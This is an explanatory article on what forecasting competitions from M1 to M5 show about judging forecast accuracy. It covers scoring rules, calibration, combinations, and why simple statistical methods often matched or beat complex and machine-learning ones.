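# What forecasting competitions show about trusting machine forecasts

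## How forecasting competitions work and how forecasts are scored

In a forecasting competition, several people or methods forecast the same things, and an organiser scores the forecasts against outcomes the entrants could not see. Entrants may forecast monthly sales, hospital admissions, tomorrow's temperature or the answer to a yes-or-no question about an election. The best-known series, the M competitions, is named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The first had seven entrants in 1981, all invited by telephone or post, and the fifth drew 8,229 from 101 countries in 2020, according to *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021).

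Forecasts now also come from weather models, programs trained on thousands of sales records, and language models that will put a probability on almost any event. Someone who has to act on such a forecast needs to know how accurate it is likely to be and how far to trust its stated confidence. Developers' own accuracy figures are weak evidence on both points, because a developer usually picks the data, the error measure and the rival method, and can keep adjusting until the figures look good. A good fit to past data is also weak evidence, because a flexible model can fit chance variation as well as real patterns. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, call it a faulty assumption that the model with the best fit will also forecast best.

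A competition takes most of these choices away from the developer. Everyone faces the same task, the organiser hides the outcomes and fixes the scoring rule in advance, and published baselines (simple forecasts that any proposed method should beat) provide a comparison for each score. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends much the same for any evaluation, including criteria set beforehand and a large sample of errors. A large sample limits the effect of luck. Makridakis, Fry and their co-authors note that nobody can realistically win a contest on 100,000 series by making random choices. But a large sample isn't necessarily representative, and results from ten American stores of one retailer may not hold for a grocer in China.

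### Withheld data, live forecasts and backtests

In the most common design, the organiser takes historical data and withholds the end of it. Entrants might receive four years of monthly sales and forecast the fifth. A contest with a single forecast date is easy to run, but its results depend on one stretch of time, which may be unusual. Electricity demand has daily, weekly and yearly cycles, so a contest scored on one week in April would show little about how well the same methods forecast January. A rolling design reduces this problem. The organiser reveals some of the hidden data, asks for new forecasts, and repeats. Rolling contests take more effort, and Makridakis and colleagues report that they have higher drop-out rates. They suggest that entrants could instead submit code, which the organiser then runs at many forecast dates.

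In a live competition, entrants submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist, so nobody can look up the answer. They can use whatever news is available on the day, as real forecasters do. The M2 competition already ran in real time, as Armstrong points out in a separate commentary. Live contests are slow and laborious because the organiser must collect data as they arrive and everyone must wait for the results. For one-off events such as elections, there may be no usable history to withhold, so a live test is the only option. Repeating the forecasts over many dates also allows conditions to change during the test.

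A backtest is a test in which a system "forecasts" events whose outcomes are already known. A developer can produce ten years of daily forecasts this way in an afternoon. Withheld-data contests also use past events, but an organiser hides the outcomes from the entrants. In a backtest, the tester has to make sure that every input was available on the supposed forecast date. For example, a tester "forecasting" last year's wind power can fairly use the weather forecast issued the day before, but not the wind speed that instruments later measured. Using the measured wind speed would be leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the forecaster.

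### The usual baselines

The naive forecast is that the next value will equal the last one. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season a cycle earlier, so next December's sales are predicted to equal last December's. These forecasts need no fitting, and they are hard to beat for some series, with share prices the standard example.

Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with more weight on recent ones. In the simplest version, the forecaster keeps a running level and, after each new observation, moves it part of the way (say 30%) towards that observation. Robert Brown developed these methods to predict demand for thousands of items in navy warehouses, and according to a 2020 review by Makridakis and colleagues, the arithmetic had to suit mechanical calculators. ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is a more elaborate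 family of models from the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. An ARIMA model predicts a series, or the changes in it, from its recent values and recent forecast errors.

A combination, or ensemble, averages the forecasts of several methods or forecasters. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) traces the idea to a weight-judging contest that Galton described in 1907. An average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA forecasts takes little compute and is a hard baseline to beat.

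The meaning of beating a baseline depends on which baseline is used. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, uses ARIMA as its baseline, and beating ARIMA is a different result from beating a forecast that repeats last week's number.

### Scoring a single number

A point forecast is a single number, and its error is the outcome minus the forecast. Averaging the absolute errors works for one series, but in an average across many, a series measured in millions outweighs one measured in dozens. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, cite a re-examination of the first M competition in which five of the 1,001 series dominated the rankings by root mean squared error.

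Percentage errors remove the units but fail when an outcome is zero, since nobody can divide by it. This is not a rare case. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, give the monthly stock returns of Disney and the sales of an industrial lubricant as examples, both with exact zeros. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a method's average error by the average error of one-step naive forecasts within the data that the forecaster had:

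$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|y_t-f_t|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

Here $y_t$ is the outcome, $f_t$ the forecast, $n$ the number of past values and $h$ the number of forecasts. In the series 20, 23, 21, 26, 24, the absolute differences between neighbouring values are 3, 2, 5 and 2, which average 3. If a method forecasts 25 for the sixth value and the outcome is 31, the error is 6 and the scaled error is 6/3 = 2.

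A method can score above 1 and still beat the naive forecast, because the denominator comes from the past and the future may have been harder to predict. Here the naive forecast itself was 24, missed by 7, and scores 2.33. We have to score both forecasts on the same outcomes to tell whether a method beat the naive one.

### Intervals and quantiles

A prediction interval is a range stated to contain the outcome with a given probability, such as 95%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. *EpiFlow*, for instance, computes coverage for each date as the share of locations whose interval contained the actual value. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes, the forecaster is overconfident.

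Good coverage is not enough, because it is easy to fake. A forecaster could state an absurdly wide range on nineteen occasions out of twenty and a hopeless one on the twentieth, and would finish with 95%. The Winkler score, also called the interval score, therefore takes width into account. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated probability $1-\alpha$, and an outcome $y$, it is

$$W=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

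and lower is better. Suppose a 95% interval runs from 80 to 120, so that $\alpha$ is 0.05. If the outcome is 110, the score is just the width, 40. If the outcome is 130, the score is 40 + (2/0.05) × 10 = 440.

The factor $2/\alpha$, which is 40 for a 95% interval, is chosen to put the ends of the interval in the right place. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the score for the extra width, but subtracts 40 whenever the outcome lies beyond the new end. The change therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is above 1/40, or 2.5%, which is the chance that a central 95% interval should leave on each side.

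*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows how much coverage can miss. It compares three ways of setting 95% intervals on a simulated series whose uncertainty changes from step to step, with 100,000 forecasts for each method. The scores below have their sign reversed, so lower is better.

| How the interval was set | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
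|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same range at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| For the smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The three have nearly the same coverage. The narrowest intervals shrink to a single point just when uncertainty is greatest, which leads to large misses. The interval score penalizes those misses, but a comparison of only coverage and average width would make these intervals look best.

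Some competitions ask for quantiles instead. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. The pinball loss scores a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$:

$$L_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

If the forecast for the 0.9 quantile is 120, an outcome of 130 gives a pinball loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while an outcome of 110 gives a loss of only 0.1 × 10 = 1. The heavier penalty for forecasting too low pushes the forecaster towards a high number, as it should for a high quantile. The Winkler score is a multiple of the summed pinball losses at the two ends of the interval. In the example above, the ends are the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, and their pinball losses at an outcome of 130 are 1.25 and 9.75. These add up to 11, which multiplied by 40 is again 440.

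Teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of the American epidemic, submitted a median and eleven intervals for each target. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains the weighted interval score, which combines them into one number. The score adds a measure of the intervals' width to separate penalties for forecasting too low and too high, so a reader can see why a team did badly. With many intervals, it approximates the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for forecasts that give a whole distribution. If a forecast is a single number, both scores reduce to the absolute error.

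### Probabilities and honest reporting

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{BS}=(p-o)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Organisers average it over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 0.5 to every question earns 0.25. Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery, add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same version.

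A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities that he or she believes, and strictly proper if any other answer does worse. For the Brier score this takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. Someone who believes 0.7 expects 0.21 from saying so and 0.25 from saying 0.9. Now drop the square and score the plain distance between $p$ and $o$. The honest answer of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42, and a claim of complete certainty has 0.30. That rule would teach forecasters to exaggerate.

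FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, made this kind of mistake. For years it gave credit for probability placed near the outcome as well as on it. Bracher and colleagues note that this made the score easier for practitioners to interpret but also made it improper.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. But in a contest with prizes, an entrant who cares only about finishing first among hundreds may do better with extreme forecasts, which raise the chances of finishing both first and last.

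Proper scoring rules can also disagree. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to what happened, while the weighted interval score also depends on how far the rest of the forecast was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one centred on 60 and widely spread, the other centred on 80 and tighter, when the outcome is 190. The forecast centred on 60 does better on the logarithmic score because its long tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The forecast centred on 80 does better on the weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it was closer. If the count were hospital beds, the weighted interval score's ranking seems more useful, since the forecast centred on 80 would have led to more preparation. No choice of rule is neutral, which is a good reason to fix the rule before anyone sees the results.

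### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Likewise, calibrated 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time. Forecasts are sharper when their intervals are narrower, or when their probabilities are further from the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Unlike calibration, sharpness can be judged from the forecasts alone, without knowing the outcomes.

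A forecaster can easily be calibrated but not sharp, or the reverse. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. Their Brier score averages 0.21. Someone who gives a 95% chance to events that happen 60% of the time is sharp but badly calibrated. They score about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

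*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses a simulation to show that the usual calibration check can miss differences between an ideal forecaster and worse ones. The ideal forecaster knew the current state of the system and gave the exact distribution of each outcome. Another ignored the current state and gave the long-run distribution every time. Two more had deliberate flaws. Over 10,000 forecasts, the standard calibration chart was essentially flat for all four, as it should be for a good forecaster. But the long-run forecaster's 95% intervals would be about 5.5 units wide, against 3.9 for the ideal one. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp, or narrow, as possible while keeping them calibrated. Proper scores measure both properties, so they can rank forecasters that a calibration chart can't separate.

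### Skill scores and fair comparison

A raw score of 0.15 means little without knowing how hard the questions were. The skill score expresses a forecaster's improvement over a baseline as a share of the baseline's score. When a perfect score is zero, as with the Brier score,

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{S_{\text{forecaster}}}{S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A forecaster who scores 0.15 where the baseline scores 0.20 has a skill of 25%. The same forecaster's skill would be 40% against a baseline that assigns every event a probability of 0.5 and scores 0.25, so a skill score is nearly meaningless if its baseline isn't given. A skill of zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means they did worse.

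Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, is sceptical of skill scores. A skill of 100% would require knowing the outcome in advance, so a low score may reflect unpredictable events rather than a poor forecaster. Small samples also bias skill scores. Wheatcroft shows that if two equally good forecasters have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected skill of one against the other, measured by mean squared error over $N$ forecasts, is $1-N/(N-2)$, or −25% for ten forecasts. The difference between their average scores does not have this bias. Skill scores are also generally improper, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, so forecasters can gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe, though for the Brier score this gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

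Scores are directly comparable only when forecasters answered the same questions, because some places, seasons and events are easier to predict than others. Dividing by a baseline's score does not fully correct for this. Even when the questions are the same, a large set of forecasts can contain few independent tests. For example, forecasts for fifty states in one week of an epidemic may all fail together. Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold-Mariano test, the most common significance test for a difference between two forecasters, has no widely accepted extension for that kind of dependence.

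## Competitions on thousands of unrelated series, 1979 to 2018

The early forecasting competitions collected hundreds or thousands of series from different firms, industries and countries, with different start and end dates, so the forecasts were less likely to fail together. Entrants had only the past values of each series and a few labels, such as whether the values were monthly or yearly. Many of the series were probably related, as Hyndman points out in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, but the organisers did not say which.

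### The 1979 study and its reception

In the 1970s most academic forecasters believed that the Box-Jenkins method was the most accurate available. Makridakis had endorsed this view in a textbook. To use the method, an analyst examines a series and its correlations with its own past values, chooses an ARIMA model, estimates it, and tries another if the errors still show a pattern. In 1974 the statisticians Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared methods on 106 series, and their results favoured Box-Jenkins.

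In *Accuracy of Forecasting* (1979), Makridakis and Hibon tested a wider range of methods on 111 series. Simple exponential smoothing was more accurate than Box-Jenkins. When they presented this to the Royal Statistical Society in London, several statisticians there refused to accept the result.

Maurice Priestley argued that a technique's performance depends on the model "which the series obeys" and on how well we can identify and fit it. On this view, exponential smoothing should not beat ARIMA, because its simplest version is a special case of ARIMA that a competent analyst would choose whenever it was right. Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted the theory. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that Box-Jenkins could do so badly "if properly applied", and suggested that Makridakis and Hibon were more comfortable with simple procedures. They advised him to read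 the psychological literature on bias.

Priestley's argument works only if a series follows one fixed model and the analyst has enough data to find it. Neither is likely with four years of a product's sales, and Hyndman calls the idea of a single true model "patently absurd". Chatfield's objection, which is harder to dismiss, was that one person had run every method in the 1979 study, so a poor score for Box-Jenkins might have reflected the analyst's skill. Specialists would have to run their own methods to settle the matter.

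### M1 and its four findings

They did so in the first M competition, or M1. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) count it as the first forecasting competition for time series, because in earlier studies researchers had supplied all the methods themselves. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported results for 24 methods on up to 1,001 series, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. The organisers withheld the last 6 values of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. Box-Jenkins took more than an hour per series, so Allan Andersen, who ran it, forecast only every ninth series, 111 in all. Two other participants used the same sample.

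The University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page lists four findings:

1. Sophisticated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones.
2. The ranking of the methods changed with the error measure.
3. Combinations were more accurate, on average, than the methods they combined, and did well against other methods.
4. The accuracy of each method depended on how far ahead it had to forecast.

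Across all the data, Makridakis and colleagues found no significant difference in average rank between simple exponential smoothing, applied after seasonal adjustment, and seven of the more elaborate methods. This first finding is weaker than the slogan that simple methods win. The results also varied by type of data. The four of those seven methods that had forecast all 1,001 series each ranked significantly better than simple smoothing on yearly series and significantly worse on monthly series.

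A year later, *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) collected seven outside commentaries and the participants' replies. Robert Winkler, who was responsible for the combinations, added figures on the third finding. A plain average of six methods beat each rival method in 53% to 70% of comparisons, and in 59% overall. A second combination, which weighted the same six methods by their past errors, won only 56%.

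One of the commentators, Robert McLaughlin, asked how much of the change in the series the methods had predicted. On 68 monthly series, the naive forecast had an average error of 20% over the following twelve months, and the best method reduced this error by 38%. But much of the methods' apparent skill had come from accounting for seasonality. When McLaughlin adjusted the naive forecast for seasonality, only six of fifteen methods beat it.

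### The objections of 1983

M1 contradicted Newbold's 1974 results, and he thought the competition was unrealistic. He wrote that forecasters look at their data and think about the business behind them, whereas computers had run 22 of the 24 methods without human intervention. He hoped M1 would end such competitions and wanted detailed case studies instead. Robert Fildes, another participant, replied that a firm with thousands of products can't study each one every week. To show what better forecasts could be worth, Makridakis gave the example of a manufacturer that spends $500 million a year on holding inventory. Reducing that by 10% would save it $50 million.

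Both sides seem right about different tasks. M1 is good evidence about automatic forecasting of many items, but weaker evidence about a central bank's inflation forecast, which several people may work on for weeks. Still, extra thought does not guarantee a more accurate forecast. In the Armstrong and Lusk collection, Robert Carbone described a separate experiment in which technical expertise, individual analysis of each series and judgemental revision all failed to improve the forecasts.

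David Pack, a Box-Jenkins forecaster, objected that M1 used a single forecast date for each series. Using a well-known series of airline passenger numbers, he had forecast the next twelve months from seven successive starting dates. The mean squared error varied between 83 and 196, although the model and the series stayed the same. Carbone and Andersen checked whether this mattered in M1 by moving the forecast date through the withheld data, which gave them 1,528 forecasts one step ahead for each of two methods. Their average percentage errors were:

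| Method | One forecast date | Many forecast dates |
|---|---|---|
| Box-Jenkins | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Carbone's automatic method | 9.8 | 10.2 |

The differences were minor, as Carbone said, but they reversed the ranking of the two methods. A gap of half a percentage point on 111 series, from one date, is a poor reason to choose one method over another.

Pack also pointed out that some series contain almost nothing to predict. If a series moves at random, every sensible method will do about equally badly on it. A contest with many such series will therefore make good and mediocre methods look alike, which Pack compared to driving a Ford and a Jeep over flat ground.

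The choice of error measure caused the most trouble because it changed which methods ranked best. Everette Gardner noted that a Bayesian method had the best mean squared error in M1 but mediocre results on other measures, while a method by Rudolf Lewandowski had the best median percentage error. Fildes, who had run the Bayesian method, found that it no longer beat exponential smoothing when he used a version of squared error that large-valued series couldn't dominate. Andersen found that Box-Jenkins was slightly ahead for short-term forecasts on a similar measure.

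Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because large errors matter more to a factory with fixed capacity than to someone who wants a typical figure for a budget. But having many measures also lets everyone pick one that makes their own method look good. Makridakis recalled that each draft of the M1 paper had more tables and less text than the last, because participants objected to interpretations and asked for the tables in which their own methods did well. Pack counted nearly 17,000 numbers in the published version, and Newbold complained that the first nine tables were hard to read.

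### M3, Theta and the neural networks

The third competition, M3, took place in 1998 with 3,003 series. The International Institute of Forecasters lists 645 yearly series, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 others. Most series were short. The organisers required at least 14 values for a yearly series and 48 for a monthly one, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, and the longest series had 126.

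Makridakis and Hibon concluded in 2000 that M3 supported the earlier findings. But its two leading methods were not obviously simple. One was ForecastPro, a commercial program that chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series. The other was a new method called Theta, whose original description Hyndman found highly complicated and confusing.

Theta fits a straight line to the seasonally adjusted data. It then makes a second series by doubling every departure from that line, and forecasts this series with simple exponential smoothing. The final forecast is the average of the smoothed forecast and the extended line. The smoothed forecast is flat, so averaging it with the line halves the slope. If sales have risen by 4 units a month, Theta projects a rise of 2 units a month. In 2003 Hyndman and Baki Billah showed that the method is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing plus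 a steady drift.

A similar caution had helped in M1. Lewandowski's method gradually flattened its trends, and Gardner thought this was the main reason for its success in long-range forecasts. Most methods that extended a trend in a straight line overshot.

M3 had only one entry that used a neural network, a flexible model with many adjustable weights. The entry did poorly, but supporters of neural networks could reasonably say that one entry proved little. So in 2006 the forecasting researcher Sven Crone organised NN3, a contest on 111 of the monthly M3 series. Entrants submitted more than 60 algorithms, and none outperformed the original M3 contestants.

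A 2018 study by Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos repeated the comparison on 1,045 of the longer monthly M3 series. The most accurate machine-learning method was less accurate than the least accurate statistical one, according to the 2020 review by Makridakis and colleagues. The three tests are not independent, because they used the same collection of data. They show that these machine-learning methods did badly on short monthly business series from before 1998, but provide less evidence about longer series or sets of closely related ones.

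### Why simple methods did well

A forecast can miss for three reasons. The outcome contains noise that nobody could predict, the method may be wrong on average, and the method may have learned the wrong thing from the particular data it received. For squared error, these add up exactly:

$$E[(y-f)^2]=\text{noise}+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

If history could be rerun many times with the same underlying pattern but different noise, a forecast's bias would be its average miss over the reruns, and its variance would measure how much it changed from one rerun to the next. A simple method usually has more bias because it leaves out real patterns. A flexible method has more variance because it overfits, which means it fits some of the noise as well as the pattern.

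Suppose sales really do rise by 0.5 units a month, with independent monthly noise that has a standard deviation of 10. We want to forecast six months ahead. One forecaster ignores the trend and uses the average of all past values. Another fits a straight line, which is the correct model. A third fits the line but halves its slope, keeping it centred on the middle of the data. Their expected squared errors, apart from the unavoidable noise, are:

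| Method | With 12 months of data | With 48 months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past values | 41.4 | 219.6 |
| Fitted line | 100.8 | 11.5 |
| Line with half the slope | 39.7 | 58.8 |

With 12 months of data, the average misses the trend by 5.75 units, which contributes a squared bias of 33.1. Its variance is only 100/12, or 8.3. The fitted line has no bias, but twelve noisy values give such a poor estimate of the slope that its variance is 100.8. The correct model therefore does much worse than one that is plainly wrong. Halving the slope does slightly better than either, which helps explain Theta's success. With 48 months, the fitted line wins easily. (Exponential smoothing would do much better than the plain average there, since it favours recent values.)

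This answers Priestley without disputing his mathematics. The right model can forecast less accurately than a simpler one when we have to estimate it from little data, and many series in M1 and M3 were short. A neural network has far more parameters to estimate than a straight line, so the problem is worse for neural networks.

Short series can't fully explain this, though. Preliminary work on M1 found no evidence that relative performance improved with more data points. One reason may be that older data describe conditions that no longer hold. The example above assumed that the trend would continue, but Fildes found that trends in the M1 data typically did not. When a pattern changes, a method that fit it closely will lose more accuracy than one that captured only its main features. The M1 paper also suggested that sophisticated methods gain least where randomness is greatest, as in monthly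 and company-level data.

### What averaging gains

Combinations did well in every one of these contests, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose $k$ forecasts are unbiased, their errors $e_1,\dots,e_k$ all have variance $s^2$, and each pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of their average error contains $k$ terms of size $s^2$ and $k(k-1)$ terms of size $rs^2$, all divided by $k^2$:

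$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i\right)=\frac{ks^2+k(k-1)rs^2}{k^2}=\frac{s^2\,(1+(k-1)r)}{k}$$

If each method has an error variance of 100 and the correlation between any two methods' errors is 0.6, averaging four methods gives a variance of 100 × (1 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 70. The typical error, measured by the square root of the variance, falls from 10 to about 8.4. Averaging eight methods reduces the variance to 65, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.6 × 100 = 60. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few methods.

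The correlation between the methods' errors matters more than the number of methods. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging four methods only reduces the variance from 100 to 92.5. If every method misses the same sudden change in a series, averaging them barely helps. The M1 average consisted of five versions of exponential smoothing and one similar method, so they probably made many of the same errors, and a more varied set might have done better.

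The formula also assumes equally good forecasts. If one forecast has an error variance of 100, another has 400, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has an error variance of (100 + 400 + 200)/4 = 175, which is worse than the better forecast alone. Gardner made this complaint about M1, where two weak members raised the combination's mean squared error above that of the other four. Averaging is still reasonable for someone who doesn't know which method will be best. The average's absolute error can never exceed the mean of its members' absolute errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

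In principle, unequal weights should do better than a plain average, but a forecaster has to estimate them, which adds variance. The weighted combination in M1 used estimates of how the errors of all six methods varied together, and it did worse than the plain average. Winkler later beat the plain average with simpler weights based on the size of each method's past errors.

### M4: two complex methods lead

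M4, held in 2018, was large enough to test whether complex methods could overcome these problems. It had 100,000 series, including weekly, daily and hourly ones. *The M4 Competition* (2020), the organisers' full account, covers 61 methods, including their own baselines. *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) sets out ten predictions that the organisers had registered two and a half months before the contest ended.

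The main baseline was an average of three simple exponential smoothing methods. The organisers' first report, *The M4 Competition*, states that none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat this baseline and only one beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Combinations again did well. INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models* counts 12 of them among the 17 most accurate methods.

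But the winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. It was nearly 10% more accurate than the baseline on the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. It was also among the best at setting prediction intervals.

Smyl's method first uses exponential smoothing, with separate settings for each series, to track the series' level and seasonal factors. It then divides recent values by the level and the seasonal factor. For example, if a shop's level is 100 units and December sales are normally 25% above the level, December sales of 130 units become 130/(100 × 1.25) = 1.04. The network therefore receives values on a similar scale whether a series is measured in dozens or millions.

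A recurrent neural network, which processes values in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, then forecasts the next adjusted values. The same network is used for many series, so it can learn from all of them how trends typically develop. The method then reverses the adjustment to get the final forecast. If the network forecasts 1.03 for January and January is normally 20% below the level of 100, the sales forecast is 1.03 × 100 × 0.8 = 82.4. Training adjusts the network's weights and each series' smoothing settings together to reduce the error of the final forecasts. Smyl also averaged the forecasts of several such networks.

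The runner-up was FFORMA, short for feature-based forecast model averaging, from a team that included Hyndman. It combined seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, with different weights for each series. To learn the weights, the team withheld the end of each series in a large training set, forecast it with every method and recorded the errors. They also calculated features of each series, such as its length and the strength of its trend and seasonality. They then trained a set of decision trees to turn these features into weights, giving more weight to methods that had small errors on similar series.

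For a new series, FFORMA calculates the features, obtains the weights and averages the forecasts. If three methods forecast 100, 110 and 130 and receive weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 109. The forecasts come from mostly familiar methods, and machine learning only sets the weights.

Both methods deal with the variance problem by learning from many series at once. Fifty monthly values are far too few to train a neural network, but thousands of series of that length may be enough. Exponential smoothing handles the level and seasonality, so the network doesn't have to learn them. Only six entries used pure machine learning, and their failure reflects their makers' choices as well as the general approach.

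Neither leading method was simple. SAS, a statistical software company, reports that the naive forecast took 12 seconds for all 100,000 series on a standard computer, while the two leaders took 6 and 32 days. That is about 5 and 28 seconds per series, much less than the hour an analyst spent applying Box-Jenkins to each series in M1. For many firms, building and maintaining such a system would be a greater burden than running it.

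### How much accuracy improved

The 2020 review by Makridakis and colleagues applied leading methods from M1, M3 and M4 to the data from all three contests. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the scaled error (MASE). Lower is better for both.

| Method | M1 MAPE | M1 MASE | M3 MAPE | M3 MASE | M4 MAPE | M4 MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 15.9 | 1.28 | 18.4 | 1.11 | 14.3 | 1.17 |
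| Average of automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 17.4 | 1.32 | 18.7 | 1.13 | 14.9 | 1.22 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 17.7 | 1.35 | 18.7 | 1.16 | 15.6 | 1.27 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 18.9 | 1.38 | 19.8 | 1.18 | 15.2 | 1.24 |
| Theta | 20.3 | 1.41 | 17.9 | 1.16 | 14.7 | 1.30 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, seasonally adjusted | 17.0 | 1.46 | 19.2 | 1.31 | 15.2 | 1.41 |
| Naive, seasonally adjusted | 17.7 | 1.52 | 22.3 | 1.40 | 16.0 | 1.44 |
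| Naive | 21.9 | 1.79 | 24.3 | 1.50 | 17.5 | 1.70 |

FFORMA improved on the naive forecast by 26% to 31%, measured by scaled error. Seasonal adjustment alone accounts for about half of that gain on the M1 and M4 data, and about a quarter on M3. FFORMA improved on simple exponential smoothing, the best method of 1982, by 12% to 17%, and on modern automatic exponential smoothing, which chooses among several versions with and without trend, by 4% to 8%. An average of automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA comes within 2% to 4% of FFORMA and takes far less work.

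These figures probably make FFORMA look a little better than it is. Hyndman helped to develop it and co-wrote the review, and the outcomes of M1 and M3 had been public for years by then. Only its M4 result came from a contest with hidden outcomes. Smyl's winning method is missing because the review included only methods with code in the programming language R.

Rankings by percentage error are less orderly. On the M1 data, simple exponential smoothing comes second on MAPE and sixth on MASE. Theta, a leader in M3, has a higher MAPE on M1 than the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. A firm could easily choose a different method depending on which error measure it used.

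The ARIMA row also supports Chatfield's point in the 1979 argument that the way people applied Box-Jenkins was holding it back. With better procedures for choosing the model, ARIMA slightly beats automatic exponential smoothing on M4 and falls only slightly behind on M1 and M3. But the improvement came from automatic selection, whereas Gwilym Jenkins, one of the method's inventors, had insisted in 1974 that the human brain builds models best.

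### Whether the series represent real tasks

Nobody can draw a random sample of all the series that people might want to forecast. The M1 organisers filled quotas for different types of data, and Newbold objected that this ruled out formal statistical inference. Fildes answered that agricultural researchers don't test fertiliser on random fields either, but assume that the non-random parts of the experiment don't matter much and revise that assumption if later results don't fit. This is a fair defence of running the contests, but users still have to judge whether their own series resemble those in the contests.

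The competition series may differ in some ways from those that organisations need to forecast. Every value in M1 and M3 was positive, which allowed percentage errors to be calculated but excluded the many products that sell nothing in some weeks. Hyndman also knew of no large competition on financial data such as share prices. Emanuel Parzen and Joseph Newton, who had entered M1, advised organisations to compare methods on the series they actually need to forecast.

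The organisers also hid what each series was, which Makridakis and colleagues suggest may have favoured combinations over individually chosen models. They cite Fildes and Fotios Petropoulos, who found that choosing the best method for each series in advance could reduce errors by up to 30% compared with using the single best method throughout. Nobody knows the best methods beforehand, so this is an upper limit, but someone who knows the product may achieve part of the reduction. A retailer also knows its prices, promotions and holidays. Entrants had such information in M5, which machine-learning methods won, but not in M4.

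## Competitions with rich related data, where machine learning won

The M5 competition of 2020 used data from a single company, Walmart, so its series were closely related and covered the same dates. The data were daily unit sales from January 2011 to June 2016 for 3,049 food, household and hobby products in ten stores, or 30,490 series, each for one product in one store. Adding these up by product, department, category, store and state brings the total to 42,840 series at twelve levels, with total sales at the top. Entrants also received prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with SNAP food benefits.

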